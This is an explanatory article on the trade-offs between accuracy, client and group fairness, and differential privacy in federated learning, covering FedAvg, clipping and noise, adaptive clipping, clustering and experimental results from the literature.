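# Accuracy, Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning: The Trade-offs, and Whether One Algorithm Can Be Best at All Three

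## Federated learning and the three things asked of it

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Clients train copies of the model on their own data, and a central server combines the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the basic algorithm at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with typed text and phone photos in mind. Google has since trained next-word prediction and emoji suggestion for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. Groups of hospitals have applied the method to medical records and groups of banks to fraud detection, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

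People who set up a federated learning system usually want the model to be accurate, to work about equally well for everyone it serves, and to reveal little about anyone's data. Each of these goals covers several measurable quantities, so a system can do well on one measure of fairness or privacy and fail another. The conflicts between these goals begin in the training procedure.

### One round of FedAvg

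The basic algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Its target is the model with the lowest average loss over everybody's examples, where loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, Fₖ(w) for the average loss on client k's examples, nₖ for the number of those examples and n for the total across all clients.

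Training goes in rounds. The server picks some of the clients that are available at that moment (a phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi) and broadcasts the current parameters w to them. Each chosen client then trains locally. It runs stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the parameters a little after each small batch of examples, for one or more passes over its own data. Client k ends up with its own version of the model, wₖ. It uploads wₖ, or the difference between wₖ and w, which practitioners call an update. The server then replaces the old model with a weighted average over the chosen clients,

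w ← Σₖ (nₖ/N) · wₖ

where N is the number of examples those clients hold between them, and the next round starts from the new w.

Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and local training moves one parameter to 2.0, 1.0 and −4.0 respectively. The new shared value is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−4.0) = 1.1. It stays positive despite the smallest client's value of −4.0, because that client holds only a tenth of the examples.

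Local training saves communication. Phones upload slowly, so McMahan and colleagues had each one do more work between uploads, and they needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which clients send one gradient per round. When they trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, each on 600 examples, the average of the two was a bad model. When both networks started from the same point, the average had much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients a common starting point by broadcasting the global model at the start of each round. But the more local training clients do before averaging, the further their copies drift apart.

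### Clients whose data differ

Drift matters most when clients hold different kinds of data. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss Fₖ would equal the overall loss f in expectation. Such data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients collect their own data, which are non-IID, and Fₖ can then be an arbitrarily poor approximation of f.

Client data can be non-IID in several ways, with different consequences. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey that grew out of a Google workshop, separates them by which part of the distribution changes. The inputs may vary while the right answers stay the same, as when people write the same words with different slants. The mix of answers may vary, as with kangaroos, which appear almost only in photos from Australia and zoos. The same answer may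 look different from place to place, as parked cars do where it snows. Clients may also hold very unequal amounts of data. The hardest case for a shared model is when the same input has different right answers for different clients, as when two people would finish the same sentence with different words. No single model can be right for both, however long it trains, so personalisation (giving each client a model fitted partly to its own data) may be the only remedy.

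The type of client matters as much as the data it holds. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" training among organisations from "cross-device" training on phones and similar devices.

| | A few institutions (cross-silo) | Many phones (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | typically 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always | a fraction at a time, with a daily rhythm |
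| Participation | can join every round | each phone probably joins once per task |
| Failures | clients are fairly reliable | 5% or more drop out of a round |
| Main bottleneck | computation or communication | usually communication |

When federated learning runs on phones, which phones take part has a large effect on whom the model suits. Phones tend to be available at night, local time, so the mix of languages and regions changes over the day. In one Gboard run on Google's older system, which trained a Japanese language model over 38 days with 6,500 phones per round, Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million available phones, of which only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be selected. A consortium of six hospitals doesn't have this problem, but it has a different one, because each client is a hospital and the people who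 need privacy are its patients.

### Accuracy, and its spread across clients

Write aₖ for the model's accuracy on client k's test data, the share of predictions it gets right, and K for the number of clients. The plain average is

Ā = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ

Many papers instead weight each client by its share of the data, Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ, which gives the accuracy on a randomly drawn example. The two averages can differ a good deal.

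Client fairness is about how evenly accuracy falls across clients. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracies are more uniform, and mostly measure this by the variance,

V = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − Ā)²

so that lower is fairer. The other common measure is the accuracy of the worst-off client, minₖ aₖ. It descends from Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, who proposed to train for whatever mixture of the client distributions the model might meet in use. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the clients' losses, so it can never exceed the loss of the worst client, and it reaches that value when the mixture consists of that client alone. Preparing for every mixture therefore comes down to looking after the worst client.

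An invented example with five clients shows what an average can hide.

| Client | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 76% |
| Mean | 80% | 80% |
| Variance | 271.6 | 8 |
| Worst client | 50% | 76% |

A and B have the same mean accuracy across clients, but client 5 gets 50% accuracy from A and 75% from B. If the clients hold 500, 300, 100, 50 and 50 examples, accuracy weighted by data is about 90% for A and 82% for B. FedAvg's objective uses the same weights, so it would favour A. This weighting is the most direct way that ordinary federated training becomes unfair to small or unusual clients.

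Variance also has a weakness. A model that scores 70% for every client has zero variance, so it counts as "fairer" than B, although all five clients would be better off with B. The worst-client measure ranks B higher.

Real data can look much like the invented table. On a dataset of vehicle sensor recordings, Li and colleagues compared the ordinary objective with one that gives more weight to clients with high loss. Average accuracy was 87.3% with the ordinary objective and 87.7% with the weighted one, a gap within the variation between runs, but the variance across clients fell from 291 to 48. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, while accuracy for the best tenth fell slightly, from 95.7% to 94.0%.

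*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists other senses of "fairness", including contribution fairness, which rewards clients in proportion to what they add to training. A client that brings a lot of good data would then deserve a greater reward, which conflicts with evening out accuracy. Here, client fairness always means how even accuracy or loss is across clients.

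### Fairness between demographic groups

A model can be equally accurate for all clients and still treat men and women differently. For example, if two similar banks share a loan model that approves every man and rejects every woman, its accuracy is the same at both banks, so the variance is zero. The model still violates group fairness because it treats men and women differently.

Let A be a sensitive attribute such as gender, coded 0 or 1, let Y be the true outcome (say, whether the applicant would repay) and let Ŷ be the model's prediction. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to give the favourable prediction to both groups at the same rate. The size of a violation is

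|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

Equalised odds requires equal rates among people whose true outcome is the same:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Some papers keep only the equalised odds condition for y = 1 and call it equal opportunity. The choice between equalised odds and demographic parity can affect accuracy. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay a loan, a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Enforcing parity would therefore require some wrong predictions.

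In federated learning, the rates can be computed on the pooled data of all clients (global fairness) or on each client's data separately (local fairness), which adds the condition "at client k" to every probability above. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, point out that the two coincide when clients' data are IID and can differ greatly otherwise. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give two cases where a model meets one and fails the other. In the first, 90% of one bank's customers are women and 90% of the other's are men, and the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. The model is locally fair because each bank treats men and women the same. If the banks are the same size, though, 90% of all men get a loan but only 10% of all women do. In the second case, each bank has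 as many men as women, and the model approves only the men at one and only the women at the other. With banks of the same size, men and women have equal approval rates over the pooled data, so the model is globally fair even though each bank rejects everyone of one sex.

A regulator looking at one bank and another looking at the whole market could therefore disagree about whether the same model is fair. Exact equality is rare, so designers set tolerances. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) uses one tolerance for the pooled data and a separate one for each client.

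### Who might learn what

Federated learning keeps data where they are to protect privacy, and regulators see value in this. AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), a notice from the Spanish data protection agency about a joint report with its EU counterpart, describes federated learning as strengthening data protection in sensitive sectors such as health. But clients still send out something computed from their data, which can reveal the data themselves. McMahan and colleagues already noted in a footnote that if a simple language model has one parameter per word, and a phone uploads the gradient of the loss on its owner's text, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner has typed. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that recovered clients' training pictures from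 uploaded gradients almost pixel for pixel. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, 2024), a survey of such attacks, concludes that keeping data local fails to protect privacy in a wide variety of settings.

Different parties can learn different things about the training data. The server sees the most, since every upload passes through it. An "honest but curious" server follows the protocol but studies what arrives, while a malicious one may tamper with the training. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Other clients see the model versions that the server broadcasts in the rounds they join. A phone may see only one version, whereas a hospital in a small consortium can watch the model change round after round. Users of the finished model see only its predictions, or its parameters too if it runs on a device they control. Even predictions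 can reveal something through membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, a correct guess can reveal a diagnosis. The engineers who run the training may also learn something by comparing models from several runs.

### Differential privacy

The standard way to put a limit on all this is differential privacy, which bounds how much any one contribution can change what an observer sees. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

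Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was used. If δ is zero and a rational attacker starts out 50% sure that it was, no output can make the attacker more than about 52% sure with ε = 0.1, or 73% sure with ε = 1. With ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%, which offers almost no guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

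The strength of the guarantee depends on how "neighbouring" is defined. D and D′ differ by one example at record level, and by all the data one client holds at client level. Client-level privacy is the stronger guarantee and the natural one for phones, where a client is a person. In a hospital consortium, the record-level guarantee is closer to what patients need, although a patient with several records, or with records at two hospitals, gets less protection than the stated ε provides for a single record. By the basic rule for groups of records, a record-level ε of 1 guarantees no more than an ε of 100 for a client with 100 records. A table that ranks algorithms by ε alone can therefore mislead, because the same ε gives different protection at each level.

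The protection comes from random noise, which either the clients or the server can add. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise before uploading, so it need not trust the server. Under central differential privacy, the server receives the true updates, limits the size of each one (clipping) and adds noise to their total. This protects against other clients and users of the model, but requires clients to trust the server.

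The model is generally less accurate when each client adds noise than when the server does. Suppose M clients take part in a round. If each adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in their average has standard deviation σ/√M. If the server instead adds noise with standard deviation σ once, to the sum, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/M. Up to a constant factor, the local version is √M times noisier, or 100 times noisier with 10,000 clients. In intermediate schemes, each client adds a little noise and secure aggregation hides the individual uploads, so the sum carries enough noise for privacy even though no single upload does.

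*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with central noise, at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ and privacy budgets (ε) ranging from 0.994 to 13.69. The lowest budget caps the coin-toss attacker at about 73% certainty. At the highest, the formal cap is so near 100% that any reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as the failure of actual attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help officials and businesses judge such claims.

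Google's newest system no longer requires data to stay on the phone. In the design that Daly and colleagues presented in 2026, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of server processors that run only code open to outside inspection. The server can then space each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise needed. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each arm, an English model trained this way used about a third of the privacy budget of the production model, and typing speed and correction rates did not change. But the system now depends on the hardware being secure. In 2019, Avent and colleagues had advised strongly against sending raw examples to such enclaves, and preferred sending gradients because a breach would then expose less.

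### What it would mean for one algorithm to be best

With a number for each aim, it is possible to compare algorithms on all three together. Let each trained model x have an accuracy Ā(x), an unfairness V(x), which may be the variance or a group gap, and a budget ε(x). Model x dominates model y if

Ā(x) ≥ Ā(y), V(x) ≤ V(y) and ε(x) ≤ ε(y)

with at least one of the three strict. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing else dominates. In the invented table, if both models have the same ε, B dominates A. Give A half of B's budget and neither dominates, since A is now more private. Bring in the model that scores 70% for everybody, at the same ε as B, and it joins B on the front if unfairness means variance. If unfairness means the worst client's error, B dominates it. The front therefore depends on the chosen measures as well as on the data, the clients, the unit of privacy and the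 observer. I mean all of these by "a setting".

Hamman and Dutta calculate part of such a front directly. For a given dataset, divided among clients in a given way, they find the best accuracy that any federated method could reach under set limits on global and local unfairness. They do not include privacy in the calculation.

The claim that one algorithm dominates can mean three things. The single-setting reading is that, in some particular setting, the algorithm is at least as good as every rival on all three aims. This is possible only where the aims do not conflict, so the Pareto front is a single point. Li and colleagues' vehicle data came close to this for accuracy and fairness, since making accuracy more even across clients did not lower the average.

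On the every-setting reading, the same algorithm must win like that everywhere, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The objective that did so well on the vehicle data did not win on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. Li and colleagues treated people with doctorates as one client and everyone else as the other. The objective raised accuracy for the doctorate holders from 69.9% to 74.4% but lowered the average from 83.2% to 82.3%. The drop is small but well outside the variation between runs, so neither model dominates the other.

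On the adjustable-method reading, a single method can reach every point on the front by changing its settings. Li and colleagues' objective has one setting, q. When q is zero, the objective is the same as FedAvg's, and as q grows, it approaches Mohri and colleagues' objective, which considers only the worst-off client. *FedFACT* (2025) has two settings, a limit on global group unfairness and a limit on local group unfairness, and in its experiments accuracy falls as the local limit tightens. It is easier to show that a method can move along a trade-off than that it reaches the best possible point at every setting, and neither method has a setting for privacy.

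This reading is also the easiest to satisfy trivially, because a program that contains every known algorithm and can switch between them can reach any result that one of them can. The claim is only meaningful if it is limited to a definite family of methods. Even then, someone has to choose the setting, and the right one depends on the data. Li and colleagues used q = 5 for the vehicle recordings and q = 0.001 for text from Shakespeare.

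## How clipping and noise affect unusual clients

A model can be much less accurate for some clients than for others, even when all of them have the same privacy guarantee. Central differential privacy limits how far any one client can move the model. Most clients lose little by this, because many others move the model in the same direction. A client with unusual data has few others like it, so the model has to learn its data mostly from its own updates, which clipping shortens and noise obscures.

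### Client-level private FedAvg

In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) made FedAvg private at client level by adding clipping and noise. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models across clients, calls their method the de facto algorithm.

Clients train locally as in ordinary FedAvg. The length of client k's update Δₖ, written ‖Δₖ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries, and it measures how far local training moved the model. Clipping shortens any update longer than a fixed limit C and keeps its direction:

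Δ̄ₖ = Δₖ · min(1, C/‖Δₖ‖)

The server adds up the clipped updates of n clients, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter of the sum, and divides by n:

w ← w + (1/n) · (Σₖ Δ̄ₖ + noise)

The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation zC/n.

After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most C, so noise in proportion to C can hide whether that client took part. A larger factor z, called the noise multiplier, gives a smaller ε, which means a stronger guarantee. Running more rounds, or including a larger share of the clients in each round, increases ε.

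The average user may lose almost no accuracy. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model that reached 17.5% accuracy without privacy, using 100 users per round. With ε = 4.6, the private version reached the same accuracy but needed about 5,000 users per round and roughly 60 times the computation. This average doesn't show how accuracy changed for individual users. McMahan and colleagues also warn that clipping biases the result, so C should ideally be large enough that nearly every update fits under it, but a larger C requires more noise.

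### Two separate harms

Suppose C = 1 and z = 1, and ordinary clients produce updates of length 1 in the same direction. The model fits an unusual client's data badly, so local training moves the model a long way and produces an update of length 5, at right angles to the others. The table shows each group's contribution to the average, and the standard deviation of the noise along any one direction.

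| Clients in the round | C | Ordinary clients add | Unusual clients add | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 1 unusual | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100, of which 10 unusual | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100, of which 1 unusual | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10, of which 1 unusual | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the unusual client's contribution is no larger than the noise, while the ordinary clients' contribution is nine times larger. With ten times as many clients of both kinds, the unusual group's contribution is ten times the noise. If only one of the 100 clients is unusual, however, its contribution is still no larger than the noise. In general, when m unusual clients agree with one another and all hit the clipping limit, they add mC/n against noise of zC/n, a ratio of m/z. Because n and C cancel out, the number of similar clients in the round determines whether noise hides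 their contribution, regardless of their share of the total. For a client whose data resemble nobody else's, the ratio stays at 1/z however large the system grows. This is one example of a limit that follows from the definition of client-level privacy.

Without clipping, the unusual client in the top row would have added 5/10 = 0.5, more than half as much as the other nine together. Clipping cuts that to 0.1, a ninth of their total. The second row has hardly any noise, but the ratio is still one to nine. Noise is random and shrinks as clients join, but clipping biases the average in the same direction every round, and adding clients doesn't remove that bias. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains that clipping shrinks the minority's gradients more than the majority's, which turns the average towards the majority's direction.

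Raising C to 5 restores the unusual client's 0.5, but it also raises the noise to 0.5, so the ordinary clients' signal is less than twice the noise. A lower C makes training less noisy for everybody but favours typical clients.

Whether longer training helps unusual clients depends on how often each client takes part. Over T rounds, a steady signal grows in proportion to T, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only in proportion to √T. But each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. If all clients take part in every round, as ten hospitals might, keeping the same guarantee over T rounds requires a z that is √T times larger, which removes the gain entirely. Each phone takes part rarely, so extra rounds weaken the guarantee much less. In McMahan and colleagues' accounting for a million users, with about a thousand sampled per round and z = 1, the bound on ε is 1.17 after one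 round and only 1.39 after 10,000. A few thousand unusual phones can therefore influence the model over a long run, while a single unusual hospital cannot.

### What happened to rare groups in experiments

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first drew wide attention to this effect. Most of its tests used a single pooled dataset and record-level privacy, where the algorithm clips each example's gradient instead of each client's update, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

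Their cleanest experiment used handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, left the other digits alone, and trained the same network with and without each part of the privacy mechanism.

| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its images, fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points, and the two together lowered it by twenty. A random batch of 256 images holds only two or three 8s. With noise but no clipping, the gradients from those few images were large enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping but no noise, the shortened gradients still moved the network in the right direction. With both, the gradients' effect was about the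 size of the noise, which drowned it out. The gap remained after sixty passes over the data, and further training used up the privacy budget without closing it.

A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones also lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces when the researchers made it private. A classifier of positive and negative tweets lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets. But in a test on photos of animals and plants, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were fairly rare. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work which found that even an over-represented group can lose more accuracy than others if its gradients are longer. Long gradients seem to be the more direct cause of the loss, and rarity is one common reason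 for them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested federated learning by training a next-word model on a month of Reddit posts from 80,000 users, with 100 users per round. The private models reached over 18% accuracy, against 18.3% for the ordinary one. Compared with the ordinary model, the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. The last result is an artefact, because those users posted mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted placeholder. The researchers' explanation is that simple texts produce small, similar updates that survive clipping and noise, while richer texts produce large updates that clipping shrinks.

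This test is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because it added hardly any. The reported settings (a noise level of 0.001, a clipping limit of 10 and 100 users per round) imply z of about 0.01, so a single user's clipped update would have been about a hundred times larger than the noise in its own direction. Such a small z gives almost no formal privacy. If the privacy mechanism caused the pattern at all, clipping is more likely than noise to be the reason.

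Noise can also undo a correction for unfairness. *Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which clients trained a model on census data to predict income, under constraints that limited differences between Black and white people. Without noise, the model was equally accurate for both groups. When clients clipped and added noise, a gap opened between the groups, but average accuracy rose because the noise weakened constraints that had been holding it down. The experiment covers only one dataset, but it shows that a rise in average accuracy under privacy can come with a loss of fairness.

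### Choosing the clipping limit

No single C suits every task, and the typical length of updates changes as training proceeds. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, proposed to let C follow the median length. Along with its update, each client sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its update was no longer than C. The server averages the bits, adds noise to protect them, and calls the result b̃. It then adjusts the limit:

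C ← C · exp(−0.2 · (b̃ − 0.5))

The limit C falls when more than half of the updates fit under it and rises when fewer than half do. With 100 clients per round, keeping the same privacy guarantee despite the extra bit requires only about 0.5% more noise on the updates. On five of six federated tasks, this rule did as well as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight.

Google has used the rule for its Gboard keyboard. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), a British English model with 6,500 phones per round and z = 7 settled on a limit near 5, which the engineers could then fix. On a German model the rule failed outright, with no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. The m/z ratio gives a rough idea of what such settings mean for minorities: about seven phones with the same unusual language in a round of 6,500 would match the noise. (Google's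 training algorithm correlates the noise between rounds, so the real figure differs.)

Clipping updates at their median length shortens the longer half of them in every round, and clients that the model serves badly are likely to be in that half. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, found that the consequences can be severe. In their example, a model estimates an average with a single parameter, μ, and without noise. About 60% of the data points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the right answer is 0.4.

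It is easy to work out what clipping does here. Put the points exactly at 0 and 1. Each point at 0 pulls μ down with a force of μ, and each point at 1 pulls it up with a force of 1 − μ, but clipping caps every pull at C. When C is below 0.6, the pulls balance where

0.6 · μ = 0.4 · C, so μ = 2C/3

A clipping limit of 0.6 gives the correct estimate, 0.4. A limit of 0.3 gives 0.2, and a limit of 0.1 gives about 0.07. Tighter clipping moves the estimate closer to the majority's value.

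Now suppose C follows the median size of the pulls, and μ starts at the correct answer, 0.4. The majority's pulls have size 0.4 and the minority's 0.6, so the median is 0.4 and C becomes 0.4. With that limit, the pulls balance at μ ≈ 0.27. The majority's pulls are now smaller, so the median falls, which lowers C and then μ again. This repeats until both shrink to zero. When C is that small, every point has about the same tiny influence, so the larger group determines the result. The same thing can happen in real networks once the model has learnt the easy examples, because their gradients become small and lower the limit while the hard examples still need large ones.

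Zhao and colleagues propose a lower bound on C. They tested it on three image datasets and two tabular ones, against a fixed limit, the unbounded adaptive rule and a method that rescales every gradient to about the same length. On a digit dataset with a rare class and a clothing dataset with easily confused classes, the lower bound raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over the unbounded rule, 7 over rescaling and 5 over the fixed limit. The fixed limit therefore did better on the worst class than the unbounded rule. Average accuracy across classes stayed competitive.

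These gains were measured on pooled data with record-level privacy. The toy example would also work if each point were a client, so the spiral is a danger in federated training too, but the size of the gains there is unknown. The floor is another setting to tune, although a value of 0.1 came close to the best result on every dataset. The median remains popular. For example, *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets each round's limit to the median length of the previous round's updates and does not mention a floor in its rule.

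### Grouping similar clients

If the majority's updates outweigh those of unusual clients, one option is to train a separate model for each group of similar clients. The server must first identify these groups using only noisy updates.

Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi (2024), in *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning*, worked on this for consortia in which each client holds thousands of records. Privacy is at record level, and each client clips its own examples' gradients and adds its own noise. The method has three stages:

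1. In the first round, each client computes its update from all its data at once. Larger batches make the update much less noisy: with the same noise multiplier, doubling the batch size cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of eight.
2. The server fits a mixture of bell-shaped clouds to the updates and gives each client a probability of belonging to each cloud. For some rounds, clients join groups at random according to those probabilities.
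3. Once the group models have learnt something, each client joins the group whose model has the lowest loss on its data. The choice itself could reveal something, so a private mechanism randomises it.

The researchers split 21 clients into groups of 3, 6, 6 and 6, then rotated their images or swapped their labels to make the groups differ. On digits, clothing and small colour photos, the method beat a single shared model, local training, a form of personalisation and an earlier clustering method, and came close to an oracle that knew the groups from the start. The group of three also benefited. The earlier clustering method often failed to find that group, and on two of the datasets its mistakes made it perform worse than local training.

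The small group's gain makes sense arithmetically. Suppose every client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The three unusual clients contribute a seventh of the shared average, which has noise of σ/√21. In their own group's average, the noise rises to σ/√3, but their signal is undiluted, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √7 (about 2.6) times higher.

Grouping helps less with central, client-level noise. It removes the majority's pull, but the server must add noise of zC to each group's sum, so a group of m clients has the same signal-to-noise ratio, m/z, as it would without grouping. *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing* (2025) found that adding standard privacy noise to existing clustering methods causes significant losses, because clients with a large influence on their group need much more noise to hide them. Its method moves randomly chosen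 updates from large groups to small ones, which dilutes each client's influence but also brings some of the majority's data back into the minority's model.

Privacy preferences can make a client unusual. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) lets each client choose its own record-level privacy budget. A client with a strict budget or few records has to add more noise, which goes into the model everyone shares. The method therefore selects clients with looser budgets more often, which improved accuracy on small colour photos by up to 10%. But training then minimises Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w), where pₖ is the chance of selecting client k and Fₖ(w) is the model's loss on that client's data. Clients that ask for more privacy get a smaller weight, so the model will fit them less well if their data also differ from other clients' data. This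 could affect patients with rare conditions, who have good reason to want strong privacy and may also need the model to learn from their data.

### Tuning errors that look like trade-offs

Private training needs different settings from ordinary training, and researchers who forget this can blame privacy for problems caused by their own choice of settings. A clear example is *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* by Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026). They trained a detector of network attacks on ten clients with identically distributed data, under record-level differential privacy, with each client adding its own noise. The server took the median of the clients' updates for each parameter to defend against clients that send false ones.

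When the researchers trained the detector with ε = 1 and the learning rate they had used without privacy, its F1 score fell to 0.007, from 0.954 without privacy. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1. The learning rate multiplies the noise along with the signal, so heavier noise calls for smaller steps. When the researchers lowered the rate in line with ε, F1 rose to 0.738, so most of the original drop came from a badly chosen learning rate.

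The gap between classes was much harder to remove. Tory and colleagues measured fairness as the detection rate for the worst-detected type of attack divided by the rate for the best-detected type, and aimed for at least 0.8. After retuning, the ratio was 0.205 at ε = 1 and 0.516 at ε = 3. Without privacy it was 0.750, which also missed the target. At ε = 1, the detector did worst on a type of attack called Worms, catching one of only five examples (20%). The result for Shellcode is better evidence because there were 80 examples, of which the detector caught 52.5%.

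Taking the median also suppresses unusual updates, and that part of the damage would be unrelated to privacy. Because the clients' data were identically distributed, the study is about rare kinds of data and cannot show what happens to unusual clients. Tory and colleagues expect uneven data to make the damage worse.

A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that private training need not widen gaps between groups if researchers tune it for privacy from the start. Demelius and colleagues tested this more broadly by comparing ordinary and private training on six datasets. They pooled the data, used record-level ε = 5, and tried up to 384 combinations of settings for each private model.

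| Dataset | Privacy widened the accuracy gap | Tuning narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | yes | yes |
| LSAC (bar exam) | no | yes |
| Compas (re-arrest) | yes | yes, and removed the effect of privacy |
| ACSEmployment (jobs) | no | no |
| CelebA (faces) | yes | no |
| MNIST (digits, one rare) | yes | no |

Tuning raised accuracy on all six, narrowed the accuracy gap on three, and eliminated the effect of privacy on only one. The findings also depend on the measure. On Adult, privacy widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, while most earlier studies used accuracy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

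It is worth retuning the hyperparameters before concluding that privacy and fairness conflict. Some published fairness gaps are probably too large because nobody did this. However, each trial run on private data leaks a little more information, so an accurate ε has to include the privacy loss from the search.

### Noise in the data instead of the updates

A title such as *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* seems to contradict all this. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), who wrote it, studied a different mechanism. Each person randomises their own sensitive attributes, such as race or sex, before sending them to the server, and sends the rest of their data unchanged. The simplest of the seven methods they tried reports the true value with probability

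e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. For a yes-or-no attribute and ε = 1, the report is true about 73% of the time.

They trained classifiers on the scrambled data from three datasets, tested them on the true data, and found slightly better group fairness with little loss of accuracy. This is plausible because a model gains less from using the column for sex to treat men and women differently when that column is partly random. But the method has no clipping, and it adds noise to a few columns rather than to the training signal, so neither of the harms in private FedAvg arises. The privacy guarantee is also narrower, since it protects only the chosen attributes.

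The "NO" in the title is too strong even for this mechanism. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that earlier experiments disagreed, and gives bounds on how much randomised data can change a model's fairness. The noise can reduce or increase discrimination, depending on the joint distribution of the data.

### Whether large pre-trained models close the gap

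A more promising approach is to learn less from the private data. A model that has already learnt general features from public data needs only small adjustments, so its gradients are likely to be shorter and clipping should remove less from them. There are also fewer training rounds in which noise can do harm.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned an image model, pre-trained on 14 million ordinary pictures, on two sets of chest X-rays containing 224,000 and 377,000 images. At ε = 8 the private models came close to those fine-tuned without privacy, with an AUC of 89.24% against 89.97% on the first set and 79.53% against 81.14% on the second. At ε = 1 the private models reached 86.34% and 76.40%. The paper also compared subgroups by age, sex and race, and combinations of these. The gaps between the subgroups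 and the whole population were no larger for private models than for non-private ones. Results for small subgroups varied more from run to run, but the differences centred on zero.

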